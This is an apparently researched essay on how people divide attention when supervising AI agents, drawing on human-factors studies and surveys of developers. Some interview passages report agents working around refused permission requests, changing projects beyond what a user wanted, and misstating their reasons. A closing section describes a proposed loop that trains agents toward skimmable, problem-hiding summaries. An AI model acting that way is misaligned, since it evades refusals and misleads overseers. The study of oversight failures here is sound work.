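In a copying task, the pattern being copied does not change. Once a person has seen that the red block is in the corner, the only risk in not looking again is that she forgets or misremembers it. This is why people in the walking experiment could skip visits and still copy about nine out of ten patterns correctly.

A supervisor who remembers a display perfectly can still be wrong about its current state, because she can't tell from memory whether it has changed since she looked. Suppose each agent changes its state (working, waiting or finished) at random, once every ten minutes on average. Two minutes after the engineer looks at an agent, there is an 82% chance that it hasn't changed. After ten minutes, the chance is 37%. If she looked at all four agents at the same moment, the chance that none has changed after two minutes is only 45%.

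The copying results therefore understate the harm of skipping a look at a changing display, and they may overstate how many looks people would skip. In the driving and walking experiments described earlier, people looked more often at things that changed unpredictably, as long as those things mattered to their task. A supervisor who knows her information goes out of date may make the extra effort to look, at least if she has some idea how quickly the display changes.

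None of the copying or headset experiments tested how effort affects checking a display for changes, because the information people needed stayed the same while they looked elsewhere. The dial experiments used changing signals, and the layout affected how people scanned them, but the panel was small enough to scan mainly with the eyes. A direct test would put changing signals on displays that people have to turn or walk to, and let them decide when to look.

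Making a display harder to reach can also have benefits. Draschkow and colleagues found that people studied the model for longer when it was farther away. In *Exploiting the soft constraints hypothesis to mitigate interruption effects*, Patrick, Morgan and Smy describe earlier studies in which making a task's goal harder to see helped people remember it after an interruption. People took longer overall in a copying task, but in problem solving they planned more before acting and took no longer to finish.

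For an AI supervisor, this benefit probably depends on whether the material changes. A finished code change stays the same while she reviews it, so making her read it carefully once instead of glancing at it repeatedly could help. A running agent keeps producing new output, so even a careful reading starts to go out of date as soon as she looks away.

### Clicks, second monitors and separate rooms

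None of these experiments involved supervising AI, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. The size of the effect should depend on how the effort of reaching a display compares with the time spent looking at it.

Suppose the engineer needs three clicks, taking five seconds, to reach the database agent's log. If she then spends 30 seconds reading the latest entries, the clicks make each look only a sixth longer. By the square-root rule, she should wait about 8% longer between looks, or 26 minutes instead of 24 in the earlier example. But if she only wants to see whether the agent is still running, which takes one second, the clicks make each look six times as long, and the best interval becomes almost two and a half times as long. So a few clicks should reduce how often she makes quick checks much more than how often she reads the log.

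People may not make that distinction. In Gray and Fu's experiment, a small amount of extra effort was apparently enough to make people rely on memory when checking would have served them better. The engineer can also rely on the one-line summary of each agent, which is already on her screen. Warden and colleagues give the example of a driver who glances in the rear-view mirror, sees an empty lane and pulls out without checking the blind spot. Similarly, the engineer might read "cleaning up duplicate records" in the summary and not open the log, which would show that the agent is deleting the wrong records.

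*A second monitor* should discourage checking much less than a hidden window does. In the headset experiment, students were not measurably slower or less accurate with separations of 32° and 50°, and people in the office task found three monitors much easier to work with than one screen with hidden desktops. The second monitor also stays in view, so a change on it can still draw the engineer's attention. If only some of her channels fit on the main monitor, she would probably check the others more often on a second monitor than in a hidden window. She may still neglect the second monitor when she is busy, because the headset experiment doesn't show that people turn their heads when they don't have to.

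*A separate control room* would lead even an ideal supervisor to check less often. If the room is two minutes' walk away, each look takes four and a half minutes instead of half a minute, and under the square-root rule the best interval between looks triples, from 24 minutes to about 73. The combined loss from looking and from undetected failures also triples, from $2.45 to $7.35 an hour. Telling the engineer to check more often would not help, because the extra visits would cost more than they saved. The copying experiments suggest that she would stay longer on each visit and try to remember more. But if an agent failed just after she left, it would run for over an hour before she saw it.

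## What do supervisors miss, and why can reliable systems make it worse?

Supervisors miss some faults because they are looking elsewhere, and others because they look straight at the fault and don't recognise it. In 25 flight-simulator studies, pilots missed about a third of unexpected events, and nearly half when the event was the first thing to go wrong. Reliable systems make misses more likely because people have little reason to look for a fault that almost never occurs, and little practice in recognising it. Researchers disagree about whether to call this complacency, since someone who checks a reliable system as often as she should will still miss some of its failures.

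### From looks to detections

Suppose a fault is visible for a time V, can begin at any moment, and the supervisor looks at regular intervals of τ. Her chance of looking while the fault is visible is

V/τ (or 1, if V is longer than τ)

If she looks at random moments that are τ apart on average, the chance is

1 − e^(−V/τ)

where e^(−V/τ) is the chance that none of her looks falls within V.

As an illustration, suppose the database agent spends ten minutes deleting the wrong records and the engineer looks at its log every 30 minutes. She has a 33% chance of looking in time if her looks are regular, and 28% if they are random. Random looks do worse because two of them sometimes fall within the same ten minutes, and the second adds nothing. If she recognises the deletion only 70% of the time, the figures drop to 23% and 20%. (The 20% assumes that if she overlooks the fault once, she overlooks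 it again. If every look gave her a fresh chance, it would be 21%.)

Looking more often helps up to a point. If she looks every ten minutes, she will look once during the deletion and catch it 70% of the time. Looking every five minutes gives her two chances and raises this to 91%, but only if the second look is independent of the first. With a misleading summary like the one described earlier, her chance of catching it would stay near 70%.

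For a dial, V is how long the pointer stays past its mark. A log remains readable long after the event, so for an AI agent it makes more sense to define V as the time during which noticing the fault would still help.

### Looking without seeing

In the dial experiments, people who looked at the right dial at the right moment tended to detect more crossings, but they still failed to respond to many that they looked at. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into one of the scans. Twenty radiologists didn't report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked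 directly at it.

An engineer checking that a code change fixes the checkout page might likewise fail to notice a line that sends customer addresses to the wrong server, even though an eye tracker would show that she had looked at the line.

People can also divide their gaze sensibly and still not know what is going on. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people whose gaze matches the SEEV model have better *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

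The participants were 61 anaesthetists at a German university hospital. Each wore an eye tracker while anaesthetising a dummy patient and inserting a breathing tube into its windpipe. During the insertion, the dummy's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute and the anaesthetic machine gave a warning. There were also less important events, such as an operating light going out. The doctors then left the room and answered 13 questions about what had happened.

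Only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed the fall in heart rate, judging by a questionnaire that asked for the rate and accepted answers within 10%. A few others may have noticed the fall but not remembered the number. On average, the doctors correctly answered about half of the questions about the patient's readings and alarms. An expert who didn't know whose answers he was reading judged that only 16 understood the patient's condition. The senior doctors, who averaged almost nine years of experience, did no better than the juniors, who averaged a little over one. Scores stayed low when the researchers left out the light and the other side events for some of the doctors, so those events don't explain the low scores.

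Nevertheless, where these doctors looked roughly matched the model. Grundgeiger and colleagues used a version of SEEV that includes only expectancy and value, which describes where an expert ought to look. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with where the doctors looked, on average, over five phases of the procedure.

Doctors who matched the model more closely were only slightly more aware. A doctor's match over the whole procedure correlated at 0.29 with the score for everything noticed, and the match during the tube insertion correlated at 0.26 with the score for the patient's readings and alarms. Grundgeiger and colleagues take this as support for using SEEV to measure how much people notice. But they tested six such correlations, and these two only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039 and 0.047). Neither would have been significant after correcting for the number of tests.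 The doctors the expert judged to be aware of the patient's condition did not match the model significantly better than the others.

The study was also unlikely to find a strong relation, because the doctors all looked at much the same things. During the tube insertion, they looked at the patient over 90% of the time and at the monitoring equipment less than 1% of the time. The time they spent looking at that equipment correlated with their knowledge of the readings as strongly as the whole model did.

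The doctors were not necessarily careless. They had to look into the patient's mouth to insert the tube, and the heart rate happened to fall while they were doing it. An engineer doing a 20-minute code review could be in a similar position. She may be right to concentrate on the review, but she will know very little about her other agents until she finishes.

### How often pilots miss the unexpected

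SEEV predicts where people generally look, but not whether they will notice a particular event. *N-SEEV*, where N stands for noticing, predicts that too. It first uses SEEV to move a simulated pilot's eye around a cockpit, fixating on two places a second. An event then appears somewhere in the scene, with its own salience, expectancy and value. How soon the pilot notices it depends partly on how far away the eye was when it appeared. If the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. Running the simulation 1,000 times gives a predicted miss rate.

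Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, compared these predictions with 25 studies in which pilots in realistic flight simulators faced unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. The pilots missed 32% of these events on average. The table separates the first or only unexpected event in an experiment from later ones.

| Where the event appeared | Missed, first event | Missed, later events |
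|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Both together | 48% | 29% |

After one surprise, pilots missed fewer than half as many events outside the window. A single failure seems to have made them consider that another might happen. They missed about as many events inside the cockpit as before. The researchers did not expect this, and they suspect that the studies they compared also differed in other ways.

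Cockpit displays also affected what pilots missed. A "highway in the sky" shows the planned route as a tunnel to fly through, and it tends to hold the pilot's attention. Pilots who used one missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without one. A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of pilots so they can read it while facing the outside world. Pilots with a head-up display missed more outside events (36%) than pilots without one (27%), so facing the right way didn't ensure that they saw what was there.

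N-SEEV's predicted miss rates for six conditions drawn from these studies had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual rates, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points. This is promising but not conclusive, because with only six points a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test also wasn't fully independent. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with the 25 studies. The limit also best fitted the data from the experiment on which they first tried the model, in which people had to notice changes in the panel that shows the autopilot's current mode. There, N-SEEV predicted differences in noticing time and accuracy with correlations above 0.95.

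The model also underestimated how much worse pilots did on first events. A first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot may not consider the possibility at all until it happens. More of the pilots in the first-event studies also had a highway-in-the-sky display, which would have raised their miss rate anyway.

The researchers had hoped to include real accidents, but in nearly all of the relevant reports the pilots eventually noticed the problem. A "miss" in the simulator may therefore often correspond to a long delay in real flight. How much the delay matters depends on V. For example, noticing another aircraft on the runway only after landing is too late.

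If an AI agent works well for a month and then deletes the wrong records, that is a first failure of this kind. The pilots' percentages don't apply to people reading logs, but the difference between first and later failures might. If it does, the engineer is most likely to miss the first wrong deletion and will be more alert after she finds one.

### Do missed faults prove complacency?

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues argued that people become complacent, mainly by counting the failures they missed. In experiments published in 1993, people in a simple flight simulator steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that handled engine faults. They had to step in when the system failed. They detected about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the system was their only task, they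 detected nearly all of its failures.

In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who monitored without automation. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They also conclude that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it.

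Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures alone don't show complacency. Someone watching several things will miss some events even with a perfect strategy, because she can't look everywhere at once. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

Under the square-root rule from earlier, an agent that fails once in 10,000 hours needs checking only about every four hours. If one of its failures is visible for just ten minutes, the detection formula gives a supervisor on that schedule a 4% chance of catching it. An experimenter who only counted misses would call her complacent even though she followed the schedule exactly. The experimenter could also mistake a supervisor who hardly ever looks for an attentive one if she happened to look at the right moment.

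This objection is weaker against Parasuraman's results, because he compared groups of people with the same tasks, but it still has some force. If the automation is usually right, people who also have to steer and manage fuel have good reason to look at it less, and they will then miss more of its failures. People who have nothing else to do lose nothing by watching it constantly. Sensible sampling would therefore also produce roughly the pattern that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, in which complacency appears only when tasks compete.

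Bagheri and Jamieson recorded eye movements in a similar multi-task flight simulation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they calculated an optimal sampling strategy and a penalty for departing from it, then applied both to that earlier data. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, because if growing trust had made people careless, their monitoring should have moved away from the optimum.

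That is good evidence against the simple idea that people look less and less as they come to trust a system, although those people were still less efficient than the others overall. The result also depends on what the model counts against a strategy, so a supervisor could be efficient by one standard and complacent by another. In this model, the optimal strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the square-root rule a system that fails less often needs fewer looks.

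Eye-movement data can't settle the dispute alone, because people can look at a display without paying attention to it. In 1997, Singh and colleagues moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking in order to steer. Participants still detected failures poorly.

People may also rely on a second system to tell them where to look. In a simulation of air traffic control, one automated system highlighted aircraft that might be on course to collide, while a more advanced one gave higher-level help with the task. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports that people were worse at detecting failures of the advanced system when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. Similarly, an engineer who reads only the lines a review tool flags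 would have little reason to look at a line that both the agent and the tool got wrong.

The dispute affects what an employer should do about missed faults. If the engineer looks at her agents less often than the stakes warrant, reminding or retraining her may help. If she already looks as often as she should, a reminder will only take time away from her other work, and catching more faults will require a different set-up.

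### Long watches and rare faults

People get worse over time at monitoring even a single display. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its hand moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and they had to report each double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

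Most of the decline came early, so a short break after half an hour would have helped more than one after an hour and a half. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI supervision, because Mackworth's task was extremely dull and allowed no other activity, while the engineer moves between agents and makes decisions. Her work may be more like Mackworth's task when all four agents are working and none needs her input.

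People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and this effect is separate from that of a long watch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. When people rarely find anything, they seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

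Some of these misses happened because people pressed a key too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer in a similar task in 2007, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. But when Wolfe's group allowed corrections with simulated baggage X-rays, where the targets were harder to find, people still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare.

A standard model called *signal detection theory* shows why even an ideal observer misses more targets when they are rare. Suppose that each code change gives the engineer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless changes average 0 on this scale, faulty ones average d, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. If a false alarm costs as much as a miss and a proportion p of the changes are faulty, she makes the fewest errors by rejecting any change that scores above

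d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

If d = 3 and she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should reject anything above 1.5 when half of the changes are faulty. She then misses 7% of the faults, the same as Wolfe's participants did. When one change in ten is faulty, the threshold rises to 2.2 and she misses 22%. When one in a hundred is faulty, the threshold rises to 3.0 and she misses 51%. This is an illustration, as real searches also depend on when people stop looking, but Wolfe's participants missed fewer rare targets than this calculation predicts.

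The engineer usually shouldn't have that aim, because approving a faulty change tends to do much more harm than rejecting a good one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and one change in a hundred is faulty, the best threshold is again 1.5. In every 1,000 changes, she would then catch about nine of the ten faulty ones but also reject about 66 harmless ones. Few people would keep rejecting changes at that rate for long if most of their rejections turned out to be wrong. Agents' permission requests pose the same difficulty when almost all of them are harmless.

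### How a supervisor can learn to look too little

The engineer has to learn from experience how often her agents fail, but she mostly learns about the failures she sees. If she seldom looks, she sees few failures, concludes that the agents are reliable, and looks even less.

Suppose she starts with the 24-minute interval from the earlier example, for an agent that fails once per 100 hours. Each failure is visible for ten minutes, and she recognises it 70% of the time if she looks. She then catches 29% of the failures, or about one every 350 hours, which is nearly nine working weeks. If she assumes she is catching every failure, she will believe the agent is 3.5 times as reliable as it is. By the square-root rule, she will lengthen the interval to 46 minutes. She will then see even fewer failures and lengthen it again, to 63 minutes and then to 73. The interval settles at about 86 minutes,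 where she catches only 8% of the failures.

It settles because the square-root rule responds weakly to changes in the failure rate. If she instead looks half as often whenever failures seem half as common, each round multiplies the interval by 3.5, from 24 minutes to 86 and then to five hours, until she has practically stopped looking.

In principle, she can correct for the failures she missed by dividing the number she saw by her chance of catching one. One failure in 350 hours, divided by 0.29, gives the true rate of about one per 100 hours. But she would need to know how long failures stay visible and how often she recognises them, and she can't learn either from the failures she missed unless she hears of them later.

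She could also track the share of her looks that find something wrong. Looking less often doesn't lower that share, so it doesn't mislead her in the same way. But she needs longer to collect enough looks to learn from, and a run of clean ones can still make her too confident. A simple model of learning, the *delta rule*, moves a person's expectation a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If she first expects trouble in 10% of her looks and the fraction is 5%, after 50 clean looks she expects it in less than 1%. A single failure would raise that to nearly 6%, which fits the finding that pilots missed fewer events once they had experienced one.

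*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes such learning in more detail, using a computer model built from simple connected units. The model reproduces the fall in monitoring under automation, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the recovery when operators get control back from time to time. Ordinary learning may therefore be enough to explain why people monitor reliable systems poorly, without assuming that they are lazy or overconfident.

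The trap is a theoretical possibility, and some evidence is against it. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants became more efficient over time, and some of the students in Byrne and Kirlik's gauge experiment learned to ignore fast movement when it was a poor guide to alarms. But events were frequent in those simulations. An engineer whose agent fails once per 100 hours gets far less feedback, and some of it arrives weeks later as a customer complaint.

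A supervisor who looks too often will soon see that the agent is reliable and can look less often, but one who looks too rarely may not find out when it gets worse. Suppose an update makes the agent fail ten times as often, or once every ten hours. If the engineer looked every 24 minutes, she would catch a failure after about 35 hours on average, within a working week. If she looked every five hours, it would take her about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks, and the agent would have failed more than 40 times by then.

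## How do people divide attention among AI agents in practice?

Developers set limits before an AI agent starts, step in while it works and check the result when it finishes, but they vary in how closely they watch it run. In one set of interviews, developers said they rarely watched a running agent. In a larger survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Developers look more closely at actions that could do damage, and less closely as an agent's requests become familiar. Most of this evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own behaviour, supplemented by a few usage figures and experiments. None of these studies tracked where people look when several agents are running. The closest eye-tracking data come from pilots supervising delivery drones.

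Foster argues that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. An engineer who divided an hour equally among 100 agents would have 36 seconds for each, enough to read about 140 words.

### What developers watch and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, partly because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential projects.

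The developers did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions for it. Others kept the default settings. Many also planned the work with the agent and divided large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately.

The developers rarely watched the agent once it was running. Most never looked for its reasoning, and those who opened a log only skimmed it. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent tended to start doing things nobody had asked for.

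Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small tasks explain this, because an agent that finishes quickly gives people little to watch. Another reason may be that people can do little about the mistakes they see. Two developers said in interviews that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. As in Sheridan's analysis, the value of looking depends on what the supervisor can then do. If she can only restart the agent, watching a two-minute task saves her at most two minutes, unless the agent can do damage in that time. Catching a mistake early in a task that runs for hours could save much more, so these developers' habits may not suit longer tasks.

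The interviewees talked most about reviewing finished work, and how closely they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was content to let the agent "run wild".

Review was slow for two reasons. Developers understood the code less well than their own because they hadn't written it, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. At the reading speed given earlier, a 600-line change takes the engineer 15 to 30 minutes to read, or 45 to 90 minutes in total if she asks for two rounds of corrections and rereads everything each time.

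### Rules of thumb for reviewing an agent's work

To save time, the developers relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan looks right, assume that the agent followed it.
- If the code passes its tests, assume that it is correct.
- Skim the changes and the agent's summary, and expect any problem to stand out.
- In an unfamiliar area, trust the agent.

The first two replace something long with something short, as the engineer might read a one-line summary instead of opening the log. This works only if the short version would reveal the problem. A plan written before the run can't show that the agent later departed from it. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Another gave the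 same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas seems backwards, because reviewers are most likely to overlook errors there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Reading more carefully might not have helped. Suppose a reviewer recognises a fault in 70% of readings in a familiar language and 10% in an unfamiliar one. Seven independent readings in the unfamiliar language would have only a 52% chance of catching the fault, lower than a single reading in the familiar one.

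Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how well the shortcuts work, because the researchers didn't check the developers' code for missed errors.

### Which permission requests do people read carefully?

Salerno and colleagues studied how people respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and turned the recurring answers into survey options. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions after saying that they had noticed such requests or weren't sure whether they had.

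Of those 107 people, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. People could choose several answers, so at least ten of those who let agents run must also have said they step in when necessary. Checking the result at the end was chosen by 52.3%, and 50.5% said they set limits in advance.

Running an agent without watching it can also be sensible. One interviewee did so when the agent was writing tests inside a single folder, where it could do little harm. Another did so and hoped for the best. The survey figure could include both kinds of people.

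| What respondents reported | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Oversee the agent more closely when the task is important or risky | 70.1% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Sometimes reduce or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
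| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Pay less attention after the agent has performed reliably several times | 31.8% |

These answers largely fit the models described earlier. People say they are more careful when more is at stake, and less careful when checking takes effort or when they have learned to expect no trouble. None of the factors they mention concerns how a request looks on the screen, but salience may still matter, since people may not know what draws their eyes.

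Being careful with unexpected requests works only if people read each request, because they can't otherwise tell which ones are unexpected. But 33.6% of respondents skim requests, and 20.6% approve them by default. Suppose the engineer has approved 50 commands that clear out a test folder, and the next command looks the same except that it names the customer database. If she has stopped reading these commands, she won't notice the change, so her rule about unexpected requests won't help her.

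Several interviewees explained why they paid less attention to agents' permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another felt that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

Reading every request still wouldn't reveal everything an agent does. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee hadn't wanted. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and tried another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. So a supervisor can't assume that an agent needs less attention because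 it has stopped making requests.

### Why do reasoning traces go unread?

In the full survey sample, 67.0% said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, but many also said they sometimes skip the reasoning. Interviewees said reading it took too much time and attention or gave them too much information. One felt that following it closely turned a user into a "maintainer of AI".

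Interviewees also described practical problems with the traces. One had seen the reasoning disappear once the agent gave its final answer. Another found the history of operations hard to verify. Agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and a third interviewee said that people can't really see what these sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using.

An agent's stated reasons may also be wrong. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when they were. This was the developer's impression, not a measured error rate. The time it takes to read a trace, and the chance that it is misleading, may explain why people go straight to the finished code.

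But finished code does not show everything an agent did. For example, it may contain no sign that the agent opened a file of customer addresses. Only 26.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they watch which files an agent reads. One interviewee wanted a picture of the file system showing where the agent had been, because the agent's reasoning made this hard to follow.

People may also overestimate how well they understand agents. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what agents were doing, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent's actions matched its reports. Almost half of the interviewees, who had more room to explain their answers, described their understanding as partial or absent.

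### What do usage data and experiments add?

Nearly half of the survey respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for such requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those users may be approving requests without reading them, or they may be reading them and finding most of them harmless.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful supervisor might reject all 10, along with 60 harmless ones she doesn't need, while a careless one might approve all 10 and reject 70 harmless ones. Both approve 93% of requests, so researchers can't tell them apart unless they know which requests should have been refused.

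Yan ran an experiment that comes closer to this, again as reported by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some had an AI model review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions while the agent was working, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

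This is stronger evidence of poor oversight than the 93% figure, but it doesn't show whether people failed to read the requests or misjudged them after reading them. They may also have been less careful in a simulation than they would be with their own files.

People may also review code less carefully when AI helped write it. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others in which pull requests written partly by AI merged faster than purely human ones and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. But the changes may also have been simpler, and the records don't show when someone read the code without commenting.

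When Zhou and colleagues tested where an agent should pause for confirmation, their 48 participants preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, so people don't necessarily want as few interruptions as possible. Without intermediate checks, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The interviewee who complained about clicking every ten seconds may have objected to how frequent or trivial the pauses were, more than to pausing at all.

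Eye tracking gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. In a code-review study that Salerno and colleagues cite, developers looked at code for longer at a time and changed their review strategy when a label said a language model had written it, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their stated intentions differed from their behavior. The study examined how people read code, not how they choose among several running agents.

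### How drone pilots divide their attention

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez et al., 2024) recorded the eye movements of six professional pilots at Wing, a drone-delivery company. Each pilot supervised two simulated one-hour shifts. The drones flew from either 10 or 24 bases. On average, about 27 to 31 were in the air during the first shift and 76 during the second.

Wing's system assigned the deliveries automatically, and the drones flew themselves. The pilots mainly had to decide whether to pause the whole operation when a crewed aircraft came too close or the weather turned bad. They used four displays on two monitors. An eye tracker recorded 61,957 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot).

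| Where the pilots looked | Share of fixations | Share of fixation time |
|---|---|---|
| Map of crewed air traffic | 49% | 57% |
| Wing's delivery interface, which showed the drones | 21% | 19% |
| Weather report | 3% | 4% |
| Chat | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Elsewhere | 27% | 20% |

When the number of drones in the air more than doubled, the delivery interface's share of the pilots' fixations fell from 23% to 19%, while the air-traffic map's share rose from 44% to 54%. The pilots may have been watching for anything that might require a decision, which the drones rarely did but a crewed aircraft might. However, the busier shift always came second, so the change may have been due to the pilots' growing familiarity with the task.

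The weather report was a line of coded text that changed without any movement to draw attention. About 52 minutes into each shift, it changed to show conditions that required a pause. The report's share of the pilots' fixations rose from 2% to 8% in the last ten minutes, but some pilots were slow to respond.

Four of the six pilots wrongly answered a question about the state of the system more than two minutes after the change in the first shift, apparently because they had not noticed the weather or had not acted on it. Three of them were still wrong after more than five minutes. The pilots did better in the second shift. Adams and colleagues say the briefings affected these results. They had not told the first two pilots when to expect an update.

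This resembles the engineer's on-screen plan, which is static and names the wrong database table. The comparison is an inference, but it suggests that even professionals can overlook a static display when one that changes more often also matters.

Adams and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, claiming that their results debunk the theory that supervising more drones harms performance. The pilots answered 93 to 96% of all such questions correctly, and their estimated workload never approached overload.

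That conclusion is too strong for a study of six pilots, especially since the researchers ran it with Wing and did not vary the order of the light and heavy shifts. The pilots also differed greatly in how often they used the displays and reference materials, from 83 to 548 times in an hour.

The task may also have been unusually well suited to one supervisor. None of the planned emergencies involved a faulty drone, and the pilots could respond to every danger by pausing deliveries. The results suggest that one person can supervise dozens of reliable machines when a few shared displays show the main threats, but they don't show whether a pilot would notice one drone going wrong among 76. An engineer with 76 agents would have to watch for individual failures like that, because each agent could be doing a different job and fail in its own way.

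### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer has to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically and understand the underlying work. But when the agent does the work, the overseer gets less practice and follows the work less closely. This makes her less able to judge what the agent does next and less prepared to take over when it fails.

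Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about automated systems in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues extend it by combining research on automation, chatbots and agents. Their evidence supports some parts of the argument much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence from people who use AI agents | Evidence from other systems |
|---|---|---|
| People approve by habit and rely on shortcuts | Interviews and other self-reports | Research on complacency and automation bias |
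| People lose track of what the system is doing | Developers say they understand agents' code less well than their own | Research on operators of automated systems |
| People lose the skills that oversight requires | Some self-reports, but no measurement over time | Studies of automation and of chatbot use |
| Training makes the problem worse | None; this is a proposal | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them |

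Some of the evidence on agents comes from 17 interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the newer one doesn't independently confirm the older one. One-time interviews also can't show that anyone got worse at spotting errors. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents.

Balepur and colleagues, whom Salerno and colleagues cite, provide somewhat closer evidence because it concerns agents. Students who used coding agents got more done at first but understood the code less well. This shows that they learned less about that code, but it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had.

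Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The study didn't test supervision, and it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of ability, because a person's brain may work differently when the task is easier.

### Could tired supervisors train worse agents?

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop between the supervisor and the agent's training:

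1. A tired supervisor approves actions quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well.
2. The developer of the agent treats those approvals as signs of success.
3. Training then favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These make it harder for the supervisor to notice problems, so she approves even more.

This loop could arise without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval instead of correct, well-checked work. But Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and present no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

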